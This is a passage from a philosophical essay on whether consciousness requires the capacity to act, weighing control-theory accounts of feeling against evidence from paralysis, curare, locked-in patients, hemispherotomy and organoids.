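Adults are the more serious problem for Merker, because massive damage to the cortex on both sides usually leaves them in a vegetative state, awake but apparently unaware. Merker replies that such damage also disrupts parts of the brainstem that had come to rely on signals from the cortex. Alternatively, a brainstem that develops without a cortex may take on work the cortex would otherwise do. The children would then show that a brainstem can be enough for feeling, but not that everyone's feelings arise there.

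Even basic descriptions of hydranencephaly conflict. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* describes people with the condition as unable to move, but Merker watched children with it kicking trinkets. The paper also criticizes researchers who compare theories of consciousness for tending to ignore these cases. In *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, a critic of Merker, published a letter from a woman who had raised a child with the condition to the age of four. She told Piccinini that he had ignored reality. Families spend far more time with these children than researchers do, but they may also be quick to interpret a smile as a sign of feeling.

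The evidence makes it fairly plausible that basic feelings need little cortex, but it doesn't show that feelings need action. Merker attributed feelings to the children because they smiled, cried and kicked. He would have had no evidence of the same feelings in a child who couldn't move.

### Emotion as control of the body

In his 2015 essay *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, the neuroscientist Seth also connects experience with regulation, but he starts from perception. According to *predictive processing*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can revise it or act so that the signals come to match. Seth argues that the basic purpose of this process is control, as it was for Ashby, and that the brain perceives things because doing so helps keep the body alive. Most accounts instead treat the process as a way of forming an accurate picture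 of the world.

Seth thinks this idea applies best to perception of the body's internal state. Suppose someone's blood sugar falls below the level their brain predicts. The brain can make the liver release stored sugar, or make the person look for food. If it only kept revising its prediction instead, the person would die. Seth proposes that emotion is this process of predicting and regulating the state of the body. If so, a person's fear on meeting a bear would include both the brain's estimate of what the heart is doing and the signals that make it beat faster. He describes the experimental support for even the basic claims of predictive processing as only circumstantial at the time of writing.

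William Powers's *perceptual control theory* gives prediction a smaller role. Powers held that behaviour is a way of controlling perceptions. A driver controls the car's apparent position in the lane by turning the wheel as much as the wind and the road require, without having to predict either. The controllers form a hierarchy, in which each one's output sets the goal of the one below. Wanting to get home sets the goal of staying on the road, which sets the goal for the position of the hands.

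Controllers can also conflict. If one device is set to hold a room at 22 °C and an equally strong one is set to hold it at 18 °C, the room stays at about 20 °C, with both running hard and neither reaching its target. Likewise, a person who wants both to speak up and to avoid notice may waver unhappily between the two. Trying harder doesn't help, because each controller counteracts the other. Powers proposed a separate process, *reorganisation*, that randomly changes the controllers themselves for as long as essential bodily variables are in error, and slows down as the errors shrink, much as the bacterium tumbles in a new direction when conditions aren't improving. Powers suggested that awareness goes with reorganisation, so we notice the parts of our behaviour that need to change and carry out the rest without thinking.

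Mansell (2022), in *An Integrative Control Theory Perspective on Consciousness*, proposes that basic experience emerges from this system. Attention, imagination and exploration then sustain it, partly by controlling the pace of new information and of reorganisation. Self-awareness comes later, when language and other symbols become attached to what the person perceives. Mansell thinks theories based on prediction don't explain how organisms keep control when many unpredictable things disturb them at once.

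Solms and Mansell agree that consciousness deals with problems that automatic regulation can't handle, and this fits everyday experience. A learner driver is very aware of the clutch, which an experienced driver hardly notices. But some experiences don't seem to involve any problem. Someone comfortable in a warm bath has little to prioritise or reorganise, and is still vividly aware of the warmth. Solms can say that pleasure is what an organism feels as a need is being met, but he would then have to explain why the bath can remain pleasant after the need has been met.

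### A common measure of urgency

*Perspectival Control Identity Theory* (Moffat, 2026) proposes that consciousness is identical to a particular kind of control signal, just as water is H₂O. This signal conveys to the rest of the system what matters most at the moment.

He starts, as Solms does, with an agent that has several needs. Let z be a list of the agent's levels of energy, water and so on, and let V(z) be a measure of how well those levels equip it to survive. If an action changes the levels by Δz, the result is roughly:

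V(z + Δz) ≈ V(z) + ∇V(z) · Δz

The term ∇V(z) lists how urgent each need is now. Suppose that eating raises energy by 0.3 and drinking raises water by 0.1. When the agent is dehydrated, water is four times as urgent as energy. After it has drunk enough, they are equally urgent:

| | Value of eating | Value of drinking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydrated | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | Drink |
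| After drinking | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | Eat |

This calculation casts doubt on part of Solms's argument. Solms says that complex organisms can't reduce their needs to a common denominator, but Moffat's agent does, using weights that change with its condition. It can still keep hunger and thirst as two separate numbers, so the need for separate categories is no reason to expect two different feelings. An unfamiliar situation makes the weights and the effects of actions harder to estimate, but a calculation can address this too.

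Moffat thinks consciousness requires more than the calculation. The signal must reach several parts of the agent at once, such as those that choose actions, direct attention and store memories, and it must keep them working on the same priorities. Those parts must also have no other way to get the same information. He calls a signal that meets these conditions a *perspectival control state*.

He uses interventions to decide which parts belong to the conscious subject. Let x be the signal, y the output of one part, and W the agent's expected success in staying alive over some period. The part belongs to the subject only if both of these hold:

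- Changing x changes the part's output and thereby changes W, so that for some value, E[W | do(x)] ≠ E[W].
- Changing y changes the signal later on, so that for some value, P(later x | do(y)) ≠ P(later x).

An electrode that only records the signal does not meet the second condition. The part of the brain that directs attention may well meet both, because what a person attends to affects what matters to them next.

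Moffat then links the signal to experience in two ways. Two states of the signal feel the same if every part of the subject responds to them in the same way. And the degree of consciousness depends on how much the signal affects the agent's prospects of survival. These claims suggest several tests:

- Scramble any portion of the signal that no part of the subject uses. Experience should stay the same.
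- Recode the signal and adjust the parts that read it so that they respond exactly as before. Experience should again stay the same.
- Disconnect every part that uses the signal. Experience should cease even if the signal continues.
- Divide the parts into two groups that barely affect each other. The unity of experience should weaken or break down.

Moffat suggests starting with artificial agents, such as a simulated creature that has to find food and water on a grid while avoiding fire and cold. Researchers can see and alter everything inside such a creature. They could also compare two agents that perform equally well when only one has the shared signal. Moffat would measure which stimuli a machine confuses and which it treats as similar, then check whether the signal explains the pattern, rather than rely on the machine saying that it sees red.

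These tests examine how an agent works inside, but they can't establish whether a machine feels the signal. A simulated creature on a grid might confuse two colours just as the theory predicts without experiencing either. Moffat accepts that humans must provide the standard, since we can compare their reports and judgements with their brain activity. The tests would be most informative in people, but nobody can yet scramble or recode a person's priorities as selectively as the tests require.

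### Could the job be done without feeling?

In each of these theories, feeling has a function, such as ranking needs or coordinating the parts of an agent. A sceptic can agree that something must perform this function and still ask why performing it should feel like anything.

Solms admits that unconscious "feelings" could conceivably do what conscious ones do. He says this doesn't matter, because evolution found one solution and might have found another. Animals can move around without legs, but it doesn't follow that we do. This answers anyone who denies that feeling has a function in human beings, but it explains less well why we feel. Once we know how legs work, we can see why an animal that has them can walk, whereas knowing how the brainstem ranks needs doesn't let us see in the same way why the ranking feels like something.

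Merker sees no reason to think that a jellyfish's nerve net produces experience, and no compelling reason why much more complex nervous systems shouldn't work unconsciously too. Since some of these complex systems are evidently conscious, he infers that consciousness has some role in them. Epiphenomenalists would reject this inference for the same reason they reject William James's argument.

In *Being You* (2021), Seth largely sets aside the question of why there is any experience at all. He thinks scientists should explain why particular experiences have the character they do, such as why fear differs from seeing a chair. If they succeed, the question of why experience exists may come to seem less pressing, as the question of what makes matter alive did once biologists understood cells. That may happen, but predicting it doesn't yet explain why experience exists.

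Mansell says a theory of consciousness should begin with unconscious behaviour and explain what consciousness adds. He proposes that it helps control systems change when they are failing. He identifies a limit of fixed controllers, but a program can make random changes to itself and keep the ones that work, apparently without feeling anything.

Jonas answered that we are living things ourselves and know from our own experience what it is to need something. He thought it would be perverse to ignore this knowledge when we try to understand other organisms. This is a fair reason to attribute feelings to a dog, but a weaker reason to attribute them to a bacterium, which also has needs but is very unlike us.

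Moffat replies that identities never follow from definitions. Nobody could have worked out that water is H₂O from the meaning of the word "water", and we accept it because it explains so much. If his control signal accounted for the whole structure of experience and passed every test, anyone who said that it merely accompanied experience would have to say what was left for experience to do. This is the best of the replies, but it depends on results that don't exist yet. Moffat also leaves open whether the signal would be identical to experience or connected to it by an extra law of nature, and control would be part of what consciousness is only if the two were identical.

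If an unfeeling machine could rank its needs perfectly well, regulation would not be sufficient for consciousness, but it might still be necessary, so the objection does not refute the intervention requirement. Only a being that has feelings but regulates nothing would do that. Most of the arguments in these theories are about what feeling does for a creature that has a body to look after. They give little reason to think that the creature would stop feeling if it stopped regulating its body, unless feeling and regulation are the same thing.

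### Does regulation have to reach the outside world?

According to Solms, feelings begin when the body's internal adjustments are no longer enough. The kidneys can save water for a time, but eventually the animal has to drink, so it feels thirsty and starts looking for water. Solms suggests that scientists can use voluntary action as an outward sign of feeling, but that doesn't make action a condition for feeling. A completely paralysed woman still needs water and air, and her brain can still rank those needs. Solms also describes thinking as virtual action, which she could do without moving. If her ventilator gave her too little air, then on his theory she would feel suffocated even though she could do nothing about it.

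She meets the requirements of Seth's theory even more easily, because paralysis of the muscles that move the body leaves the brain's influence on the heart and glands largely intact. He argues that things we perceive seem real because the brain predicts how they would change if we acted, and he stresses that we don't have to act. Merker's theory needs a working system for selecting actions, but not muscles to carry them out. In perceptual control theory, controllers can reorganise inside the brain, with imagination supplying some of the perceptions that movement normally would.

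Moffat's theory has more trouble with her. It measures consciousness by how much the control signal affects survival, but if nurses and machines meet all her needs whatever she feels, changing the signal may hardly affect how long she lives. The theory then seems to imply that good nursing makes her less conscious. Moffat distinguishes between a signal that is active within the agent and one that helps the agent survive, so he could avoid this result by tying consciousness to activity alone instead. But that would weaken the theory's connection with life and need.

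Apart from Moffat's, these theories don't support the claim that consciousness requires the capacity to move. At most, they support the claim that it requires the capacity to act, where regulating the body or choosing between needs counts as acting. Some brain tissue would fail even this weaker requirement. A piece of cortex with no connection to a brainstem or a body has no needs to rank and no heartbeat to control, so if it had experiences, Solms and Merker would be wrong about where consciousness comes from.

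## What do paralysed and disconnected brains show?

The completely paralysed woman and the piece of cortex without a body have real counterparts. Illness and drugs can leave a person unable to move any muscle at will. Surgeons treating epilepsy sometimes disconnect a whole hemisphere from the rest of the nervous system and leave it alive in the skull. The more contact with the world a brain can lose and still have experiences, the fewer versions of the intervention requirement can be true.

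### One movement left

People with *locked-in syndrome* have lost nearly all movement, usually through damage to the pons, a part of the brainstem that carries motor commands to the body. Bayne and colleagues explain that the damage may spare only the pathway for blinking and moving the eyes up and down. These patients can still see and hear, and many hold conversations with their eyes. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), by blinking his left eye when an assistant reciting the alphabet reached the right letter.

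Locked-in syndrome counts against the idea that people experience less as they become able to do less. Bauby had lost almost all his power to act, yet he described his days, memories and daydreams in detail. But the syndrome doesn't refute any version of the requirement, because choosing a letter by blinking is an action.

### Awake under curare

Curare, a plant poison used on arrows by South American hunters, blocks signals from nerves to muscles. Doctors long disagreed about whether it also dulls the mind. According to *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*, the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard cited survivors of curare poisoning who said they had stayed conscious while paralysed. Some doctors in the 1940s nevertheless gave it to infants and children as their only anaesthetic. The children old enough to talk complained afterwards that they had felt everything,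 according to a history by the University of California, San Francisco.

The anaesthetist Scott Smith tested the drug on himself on 10 January 1946. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* gives the timings. His colleagues began to inject a purified extract of curare at 2:11 pm. He had agreed to speak for as long as he could and then signal with whatever muscles still worked. By 2:20 he couldn't speak, but he could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26 he was still answering questions correctly and could feel pain, although he could no longer open his eyes or breathe by himself. He then lost his remaining movements. His colleagues put a tube into his windpipe at 2:45 and gave him an antidote at 2:51.

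Their 1947 report concluded that the drug had not affected his consciousness, memory or senses. Afterwards, he could describe what had happened around him while he was unable to move. In an interview thirty years later, he remembered feeling that he was drowning and that he would have given anything for one deep breath.

The experiment is hard to reconcile with theories that thought depends on the muscles. The psychologist Washburn (1928) proposed that all thinking involves tentative movements, mainly small ones in the eyes, fingers and speech muscles, and that anything that interferes with them inhibits thought. But Smith could still follow events while all of those muscles were paralysed.

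Smith's case refutes the present-action version if acting means moving one's body. It also refutes the capacity version if that version requires the ability to move at that moment. A defender can reply that Smith was like the prisoner in chains, since his brain could still issue commands to move.

There is some evidence that such commands still affect experience. The paralysed volunteers in the 2011 eye-movement experiment also tried to look away from a point of light in a dark room. Four of the six saw the light move in the direction they were trying to look, and three could control its apparent movement at will. If issuing a command counts as acting, these volunteers were acting, and the evidence from curare refutes neither version.

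Researchers have also used paralysed volunteers to check whether brain recordings can reveal consciousness. In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) analysed electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Six healthy people were first awake and able to move, then awake and completely paralysed, and finally paralysed and deeply sedated. The researchers trained a program to tell normal wakefulness from sedation using one EEG measure at a time, then gave it five-second segments from volunteers who were awake but paralysed.

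Most measures failed. The program classed all of these segments as unaware when it relied on how far the recording could be compressed, and it did almost as badly when it used the power of the fastest brain waves. But it classed 93% of the segments correctly when it used the power of alpha waves (around 10 Hz). These figures are rough because there were only six volunteers.

The likely explanation is that the electrodes also pick up fast electrical signals from muscles in the head and neck. These signals are normally a fairly good sign of consciousness, but a paralysing drug removes them while the person remains conscious.

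### Following commands in a scanner

Curare paralyses healthy people for a short time, whereas a brain injury can leave someone with no visible responses for years. The injury may damage the systems that produce movement commands as well as the pathways that carry them.

*Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months when Adrian Owen and colleagues tested her in 2006. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner tracked changes in her brain's blood supply. After each request, blood flow increased in the same areas as in healthy volunteers. Some critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the activity automatically. Owen and colleagues replied that the activity had continued for about thirty seconds,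 until they told her to rest, which is a long time for an automatic reaction to a word.

In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues reported that five of 54 patients with severe brain injuries could change their brain activity on request. One of them answered questions about his life by imagining tennis for one answer and his home for the other.

The largest study so far, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), gathered results from 353 adults tested with fMRI, EEG or both at six centres. Of the 241 who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in at least one of these tests. Some of the 241 showed other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. The published percentages imply that about 140 showed no such signs, and that about 28 of these, or one in five, responded in at least one test.

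The tests also miss many people who could follow a command. Of 112 patients who did so visibly at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed. Even among healthy volunteers in earlier studies, the pass rate ranged from 70% to 100%. If the tests missed the same proportion of able patients in both groups, the true number in the unresponsive group would be about:

60 / 0.38 ≈ 158 of 241, or roughly two thirds

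This is only an illustration, because the two groups have different injuries and nobody knows what proportion the tests miss in the unresponsive group. The rate also ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. Patients tested months after their injuries had to have survived that long and reached a specialised hospital, so the 25% may not apply to everyone with such injuries.

The patients who passed are a stronger counterexample than Smith to the claim that a conscious being must be able to move, because for many of them the loss of movement was neither brief nor confined to the muscles. A few may have been able to make small movements that nobody noticed, but it would be surprising if all 60 could.

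Patients who can imagine playing tennis on request don't refute the mental-action version, because imagining the game for half a minute is a mental action. Any counterexample would be among the patients who failed the task. Bayne and colleagues point out that some patients may fail because they can't understand the request or keep their attention on it, rather than because they are unconscious.

### When no intention has any effect

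Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Some people with ALS become locked in and then lose control of their eyes too. According to *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024), this *complete locked-in state* rules out communication and even prevents doctors from detecting consciousness. Unlike Smith's paralysis, it doesn't wear off, and the person has usually seen it coming for years, which Owen's patient had not.

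A brain–computer interface might let such patients communicate, because it turns brain activity directly into signals for a computer. In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer reviewed attempts to train 35 severely paralysed people to use one. Seven were completely locked in, and none of them learned to answer even yes or no. Among the others, how well people did was unrelated to how severely they were paralysed, so losing the last movement seemed to matter in a way that earlier losses did not.

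Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that goal-directed thought might die out in completely locked-in people. They took the idea from research on learning, which shows that a rat trained to press a lever for food will stop pressing if the food no longer comes. When a completely locked-in person intends to turn her head or ask for water, nothing happens, so she might stop forming intentions for the same reason.

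If the hypothesis were right, the ability to act would be a causal condition for directing one's thoughts. This would give the intervention requirement some support, because anyone who accepts the mental-action version would have to conclude that these patients lose consciousness when their goal-directed thought dies out. But that conclusion depends on the mental-action version, and the hypothesis is not evidence for it. A rat that has stopped pressing the lever can still feel hungry and hear a noise, and a patient who had given up trying to do anything might still hear the radio and feel an itch.

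The analogy with the rat also suggests that the loss may be reversible. Rats that have stopped pressing usually start again soon after the lever begins to deliver food. A completely locked-in person might therefore regain goal-directed thought if one of their intentions began to have an effect.

The seven failures may also have more ordinary explanations. ALS can damage parts of the brain involved in planning, and long illness can disturb sleep and make attention unreliable. People who can't move their eyes see poorly, which makes it hard to learn from a screen. The patients' thinking may have been intact, but the interfaces unsuitable for them.

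In 2017 Ujwal Chaudhary, Birbaumer and colleagues seemed to refute the hypothesis. They reported that four completely locked-in patients had answered yes-or-no questions through changes in blood oxygen, detected by sensors on the head, and that about 70% of the answers were correct. Someone guessing would get at least 14 out of 20 questions right about 6% of the time, but at least 70 out of 100 only about once in 25,000 attempts. The result therefore depended on complete records of many questions.

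Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the patients had communicated. The German Research Foundation then investigated and found that the records were incomplete and that the researchers had committed scientific misconduct. The journal retracted the paper in 2019, although Birbaumer stood by its findings. Losing this evidence that the four patients could answer questions doesn't show that they couldn't think.

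Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) provided better evidence in *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*. They implanted two grids of 64 tiny electrodes each in areas of a man's brain that control movement. He had ALS and could no longer communicate by any movement. A computer played a tone that rose or fell with the firing rate of selected nerve cells, and he learned to change the tone. To spell, he used high and low tones to answer yes or no as the computer read out groups of letters and then single letters.

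*Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* describes how the training tasks gradually became more complex. In free spelling, the man had to select each group of letters and each letter twice, once to identify it and once to confirm it. He managed only about one letter a minute, and on many days he produced nothing intelligible. On other days he spelled whole sentences, including requests about his care and messages to his family.

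Chaudhary and Birbaumer co-wrote both the retracted paper and this one, so independent replication matters more than usual. But coherent sentences in a person's own language are much harder to produce by chance than a run of correct yes-or-no answers.

The patient's case shows that goal-directed thought does not always die out in the complete locked-in state. He had to try one strategy after another to learn to control the tone, so his capacity to pursue a goal must have survived until the implant gave it an effect. A single case can't show how often this happens. He had also used an eye-tracker to control a computer from August 2016 to August 2017, so he had not spent a decade unable to affect anything. Thought might still fade in people who wait longer, and the seven patients who failed may have differed from him in ways that nobody measured.

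He is the best counterexample so far to the claim that consciousness requires the capacity for bodily movement, because he was conscious after permanently losing useful movement. His messages are weaker evidence against requiring a power to intervene in the world, since he could act on the world again through the implant by the time he sent them. The more important period is just before he gained control, when he was already listening and trying.

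### Losing the senses as well

Everyone described so far could still hear. In severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, the immune system attacks the nerves outside the brain, blocking many incoming signals and all outgoing commands. According to Bayne and colleagues, the paralysis can be so complete that it looks like brain death, although scans show a normal brain and EEG may show ordinary wakefulness. Many patients report vivid dreams and hallucinations in the early stages, while they can still communicate. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while completely paralysed, but most are confused about that time and remember little.

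Ketamine can have a similar effect for a shorter time. At some doses it blocks sensation from the body and the outside world thoroughly enough for surgery, but patients may still have intense and sometimes terrifying experiences. Dreams also occur while most sensation and movement are shut off.

These cases count against the idea that experience needs a continuing exchange with the world, in which a person acts and senses the result. That is a problem for the present-action version, at least if it concerns the world outside the brain, but less of a problem for the sensorimotor theory if that theory requires knowledge rather than motion. The mental-action version is again not ruled out, because someone who is hallucinating may also be directing her thoughts.

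The separation from the world is not quite complete, however. Some nerves usually keep working in Guillain–Barré syndrome, and a loud enough noise will wake a dreamer. More importantly, these people can be reconnected, which is how we know they had experiences.

### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues call a conscious system an *island of awareness* if sensory input doesn't shape its experiences and it can't express them through movement. Such a system would be more isolated than Owen's patient, who heard the researchers' instructions. Integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, allows for such islands. The intervention requirement rules them out if it means that a conscious system must be able to act on something outside the brain.

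One candidate is a brain outside its skull. In 2019 Zvonimir Vrselja and colleagues connected pig brains, up to four hours after death, to a system that supplied oxygen and nutrients in a solution. They restored circulation and many cell functions for several hours. Individual connections between nerve cells became active, but the team saw no sign of organised activity across the brain. The solution contained a substance that suppresses nerve cells, so the brains might have been more active without it. In an earlier experiment on isolated guinea-pig brains, which used no such substance, signals still passed through chains of nerve cells. There is no good reason to think that any of these brains was conscious, but an experiment like the one on pigs, without the suppressing substance, would make it hard to avoid asking whether the brains were conscious.

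Some philosophers doubt that a brain could have experiences without something like a body. In 2011 Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli argued that a vat capable of keeping a brain conscious would have to respond to the brain's activity and continuously regulate its chemistry, which would make it a substitute body. This is a reasonable point about what a living brain needs, but it gives little support to the idea that consciousness requires the power to intervene in the world. If a brain's need for blood counted as action, the requirement would be trivial, just as it would be if warming the skull counted.

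A more realistic candidate is the hemisphere disconnected in a *hemispherotomy*. In this operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between a damaged hemisphere and the rest of the brain, including the brainstem and the thalamus. They leave the hemisphere in place with its blood supply. It then sends no commands and receives no sensory signals, except in some cases through a remaining connection for smell. The child is conscious after the operation and can describe experiences that depend on the other hemisphere. The question is whether the isolated hemisphere also has separate experiences that the child can't report.

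### What slow waves reveal

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared EEG recordings of ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back and side in the other three. The later recordings took place between about seven months and three years after the operation. Large waves slower than two per second had appeared over the isolated cortex, as they do in deep sleep, while activity in the other hemisphere looked like wakefulness.

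The researchers also measured how quickly the power of the brain's activity falls as its frequency rises. On logarithmic scales the fall is close to a straight line:

log(power) = a + b × log(frequency)

The slope b is called the spectral exponent. If b is −2, activity at 10 Hz has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 Hz, and if b is −3 it has a thousandth. In earlier studies the exponent was more negative in people who were deeply asleep, under general anaesthesia or in a vegetative state than in people who were awake. In all ten children it became more negative over the disconnected cortex after surgery. The values fell between those recorded from 44 healthy children in the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep.

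This measure is less prone to the problem that Halder and colleagues found, because Colombo and colleagues left out frequencies above 20 Hz, where muscles interfere most. They also used each child's other hemisphere as a comparison under the same conditions.

Slow waves plausibly go with an absence of experience because large numbers of nerve cells fall silent together for a moment during each wave. These silences interrupt the long, varied exchanges between brain areas that are necessary for consciousness according to many theories. In sleep studies, when researchers wake people and ask what was going through their minds, people are also less likely to report a dream if slow waves were strong and fast activity was weak. The waves in the isolated cortex look most like a small, shallow kind that predicts reports of no experience at all.

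None of this proves that the isolated cortex has no experiences. In one large survey, people woken from the deepest sleep reported some experience about 30% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have very strong slow waves while awake and plainly conscious. Electrodes on the scalp may also miss a small area of cortex that is behaving as if awake. The isolated cortex also differs from a cortex in normal deep sleep. Its slow waves are smaller and longer, and it lacks spindles, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. Even if slow waves indicate unconsciousness in a sleeping brain, they may not do so in a brain that has them for a different reason.

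Scans of blood flow are less conclusive. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found in two children that activity in different areas of the isolated hemisphere still rose and fell together, much as in an intact brain. A computer program classified the pattern as most like that of patients with minimal consciousness. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (2026) also found continuing activity in a network that is active when healthy people daydream or reflect. But Colombo and colleagues point out that such networks can persist in coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep, and that psychedelic drugs can disrupt them during vivid experiences. The slow waves are therefore better evidence, and they make it more likely than not that the isolated hemisphere feels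 little or nothing.

Even if the disconnected hemisphere feels nothing, this would hardly support the intervention requirement. The surgery removes the hemisphere's contact with the world, but it also removes the signals from the brainstem and thalamus that keep the cortex awake. The recordings suggest that the loss of these signals slows the hemisphere's activity, since the other hemisphere also lost its connections with its neighbour and didn't slow down significantly. The surgery therefore doesn't isolate the effect of losing the capacity to act, because it also removes signals on which experience probably depends.

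A better test would keep the isolated cortex awake. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might replace the missing signals and perhaps restore some form of consciousness. This could work if the brainstem only starts the process in the cortex, but stimulating the cortex would not be enough if brainstem activity is itself part of experience, as Solms and Merker would expect.

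### A brain that never acted

If an isolated hemisphere did have experiences, it would refute the capacity version for every kind of action on the outside world, but not the history version, because the hemisphere spent years as part of a child who reached, crawled and looked around. Smith, Bauby, Owen's patient and the man with the implant don't refute the history version either, since they all moved normally into adulthood. Even a child paralysed since birth might not be a counterexample, because a fetus begins to move within the first few months of pregnancy, long before its cortex is mature.

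*Cerebral organoids* are small pieces of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, mainly to study diseases of the developing brain. They have no blood vessels and lack the overall layout of a brain, but some produce complex waves that partly resemble the EEG of babies born very early. Most have never had a sense organ or a muscle to control. If one of these had experiences, the history version would be false, unless a defender counted its internal activity as acting.

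In *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024), Croxford and Bayne argue that organoids of this kind are not plausible candidates for consciousness. One of their arguments is that consciousness depends on having a body. Another is that it depends on representing things, which tissue that has never had contact with the world seems unable to do. Colombo and colleagues note that some arguments against conscious organoids don't apply to an isolated hemisphere, because it developed in a human body that was in contact with its surroundings.

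But Croxford and Bayne's argument isn't independent evidence for the history version, because anyone who doubts that experience requires past involvement with the world will also doubt the premise about bodies. The part about representation is stronger, but it supports only a need for some contact with the world, which could be sensory. An organoid that received signals from an artificial eye and controlled nothing might have something to represent without ever having acted.

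### A mind with no output

Everyone whom researchers have confirmed to be conscious gave some sign of it. Smith and some people with Guillain–Barré syndrome described their experiences after they recovered. Owen's patient imagined tennis on request, and the man with the implant changed a tone. Each could therefore act, at least mentally, when they gave the sign.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that all conscious beings can act. Suppose that a system has no output and never will have. It will fail to give a sign whether or not it is conscious, so its silence shouldn't change anybody's opinion:

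P(silent | conscious) / P(silent | not conscious) = 1 / 1 = 1

Researchers could not confirm consciousness in any such system, even if all of them were conscious. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore no evidence that consciousness requires the power to intervene in the world.

Researchers can still make an indirect case by finding a pattern of brain activity that goes with consciousness in people who can report it, and then looking for the same pattern in an island. But they have to assume that the pattern means the same thing there. Halder and colleagues knew that the paralysed people they tested were awake, so they could show that their measures had failed. Nobody could discover a similar mistake about an isolated hemisphere this way.

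Temporary losses are easier to study because the person may be able to describe them later, but this method also depends on memory. In the *isolated forearm technique*, anaesthetists use a tight cuff to keep a paralysing drug out of one arm, so that a patient who is aware during an operation can squeeze a hand when asked. Some patients squeeze, and most of them don't remember it. Without the cuff, nobody would have had reason to think that the patients who forgot had been aware.

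## Is mental action enough, and could a subject lack even that?

A patient who imagines playing tennis when a researcher asks her to is performing a *mental action*. Working out a sum and listening to a single voice in a noisy room are also mental actions. *The Phenomenology of Agency* (Bayne, 2008) describes a person whose flat is on fire and who stops for a second to decide whether to go back for the only copy of a manuscript. She experiences deciding as something she does, not as a movement in her head, although it presumably involves movement there.

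Defenders of the intervention requirement can therefore drop the demand for bodily action and require only the power to direct one's own mind. They then need a reason to think that experience depends on this power, and an explanation of the many experiences that nobody seems to be directing.

### Steering one's thoughts while awake

Brian O'Shaughnessy argued in *Consciousness and the World* (2000) that bodily action can't be essential to being awake, because people can be awake while completely paralysed. If the will contributes anything to wakefulness, it must be the mental will. He compared waking thought with dreams, in which a monster may give way to a football match and the dreamer has no idea why. A waking person whose thoughts go from the price of a train ticket to her sister's birthday usually knows how she got there, because she was working out whether to visit. O'Shaughnessy thought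 that only a mind that directs its own thinking can understand its progress in this way, and that intentional mental activity links past, present and future.

Daydreams are a problem for this argument. A woman on a bus may picture a football match, then tonight's dinner, then a film star, without knowing what will come next, and she is awake throughout. O'Shaughnessy answered that an intention lies behind each change of scene, but there seems to be little reason to believe this except to save the theory. Connecting past and present doesn't seem to take an action either. Hearing a tune requires retaining the last few notes as the next one arrives, and this happens even to people trying not to listen. O'Shaughnessy himself accepted that passive experiences retain the past too.

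One of two related arguments in Matthew Soteriou's *The Mind's Construction* (2013) is that a waking person who imagines a dog knows she is imagining it because imagining is something she does, or at least could step in and stop. A dreamer usually lacks this knowledge. But people also find out that they were dreaming just by waking up, which isn't something they do.

His other argument concerns reasoning from a supposition. A detective who believes that the butler is innocent might set this belief aside to see what follows. Only a rule that she imposed on herself then stops her from relying on it. Soteriou concludes that she is conscious of herself as an agent when she reasons this way. However, a supposition can also simply occur to someone, and a person staring at the sea may not be supposing anything.

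Even if all these arguments worked, they would show only that being *awake* requires mental action. O'Shaughnessy and Soteriou both explain dreams by the absence of mental agency. If they are right, and dreams are experiences, then a person can have experiences without directing her thoughts at the time. That would be evidence against the mental-action version, at least if that version requires action in the present.

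### Is everything we are conscious of a reason to act?

In 2024 Liu, a philosopher who draws on Husserl, tried to extend the argument from wakefulness to consciousness in general. He defines agency as the capacity to exert one's power for a reason, and he counts mental exertions as well as bodily ones. The reason needn't be a good one. If you hear a noise and close the window, the noise is your reason, even if it was a siren and you should have run. Having a reason doesn't require deliberation either, so a dog can have a reason to look for a bone. But you must be conscious of the reason, so pulling your hand out of a fire before you notice the heat is a reflex rather than an exercise of agency.

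His argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent exerts its power for reasons, and something can be an agent's reason only if the agent is conscious of it.
2. Everything a subject is conscious of is either a potential reason for a possible exertion of its power or that exertion itself.
3. Nothing can be a potential reason except in relation to a capacity to exert power for reasons, which is agency.
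4. So agency is constitutive of consciousness.

For example, noticing a laptop gives you a potential reason to use it, and your own anger gives you a potential reason to calm down. Liu claims that the overall state of being conscious requires agency, not that people control each of their experiences.

Liu distinguishes two kinds of constitutive condition. A *conceptually* constitutive condition is part of the concept, as being in space is part of the concept of a physical object. An *instantially* constitutive one holds in every instance without being part of the concept, as extension does for colour. He holds that agency is instantially constitutive of consciousness, so no possible being has experiences without agency. He allows that agency may also require consciousness.

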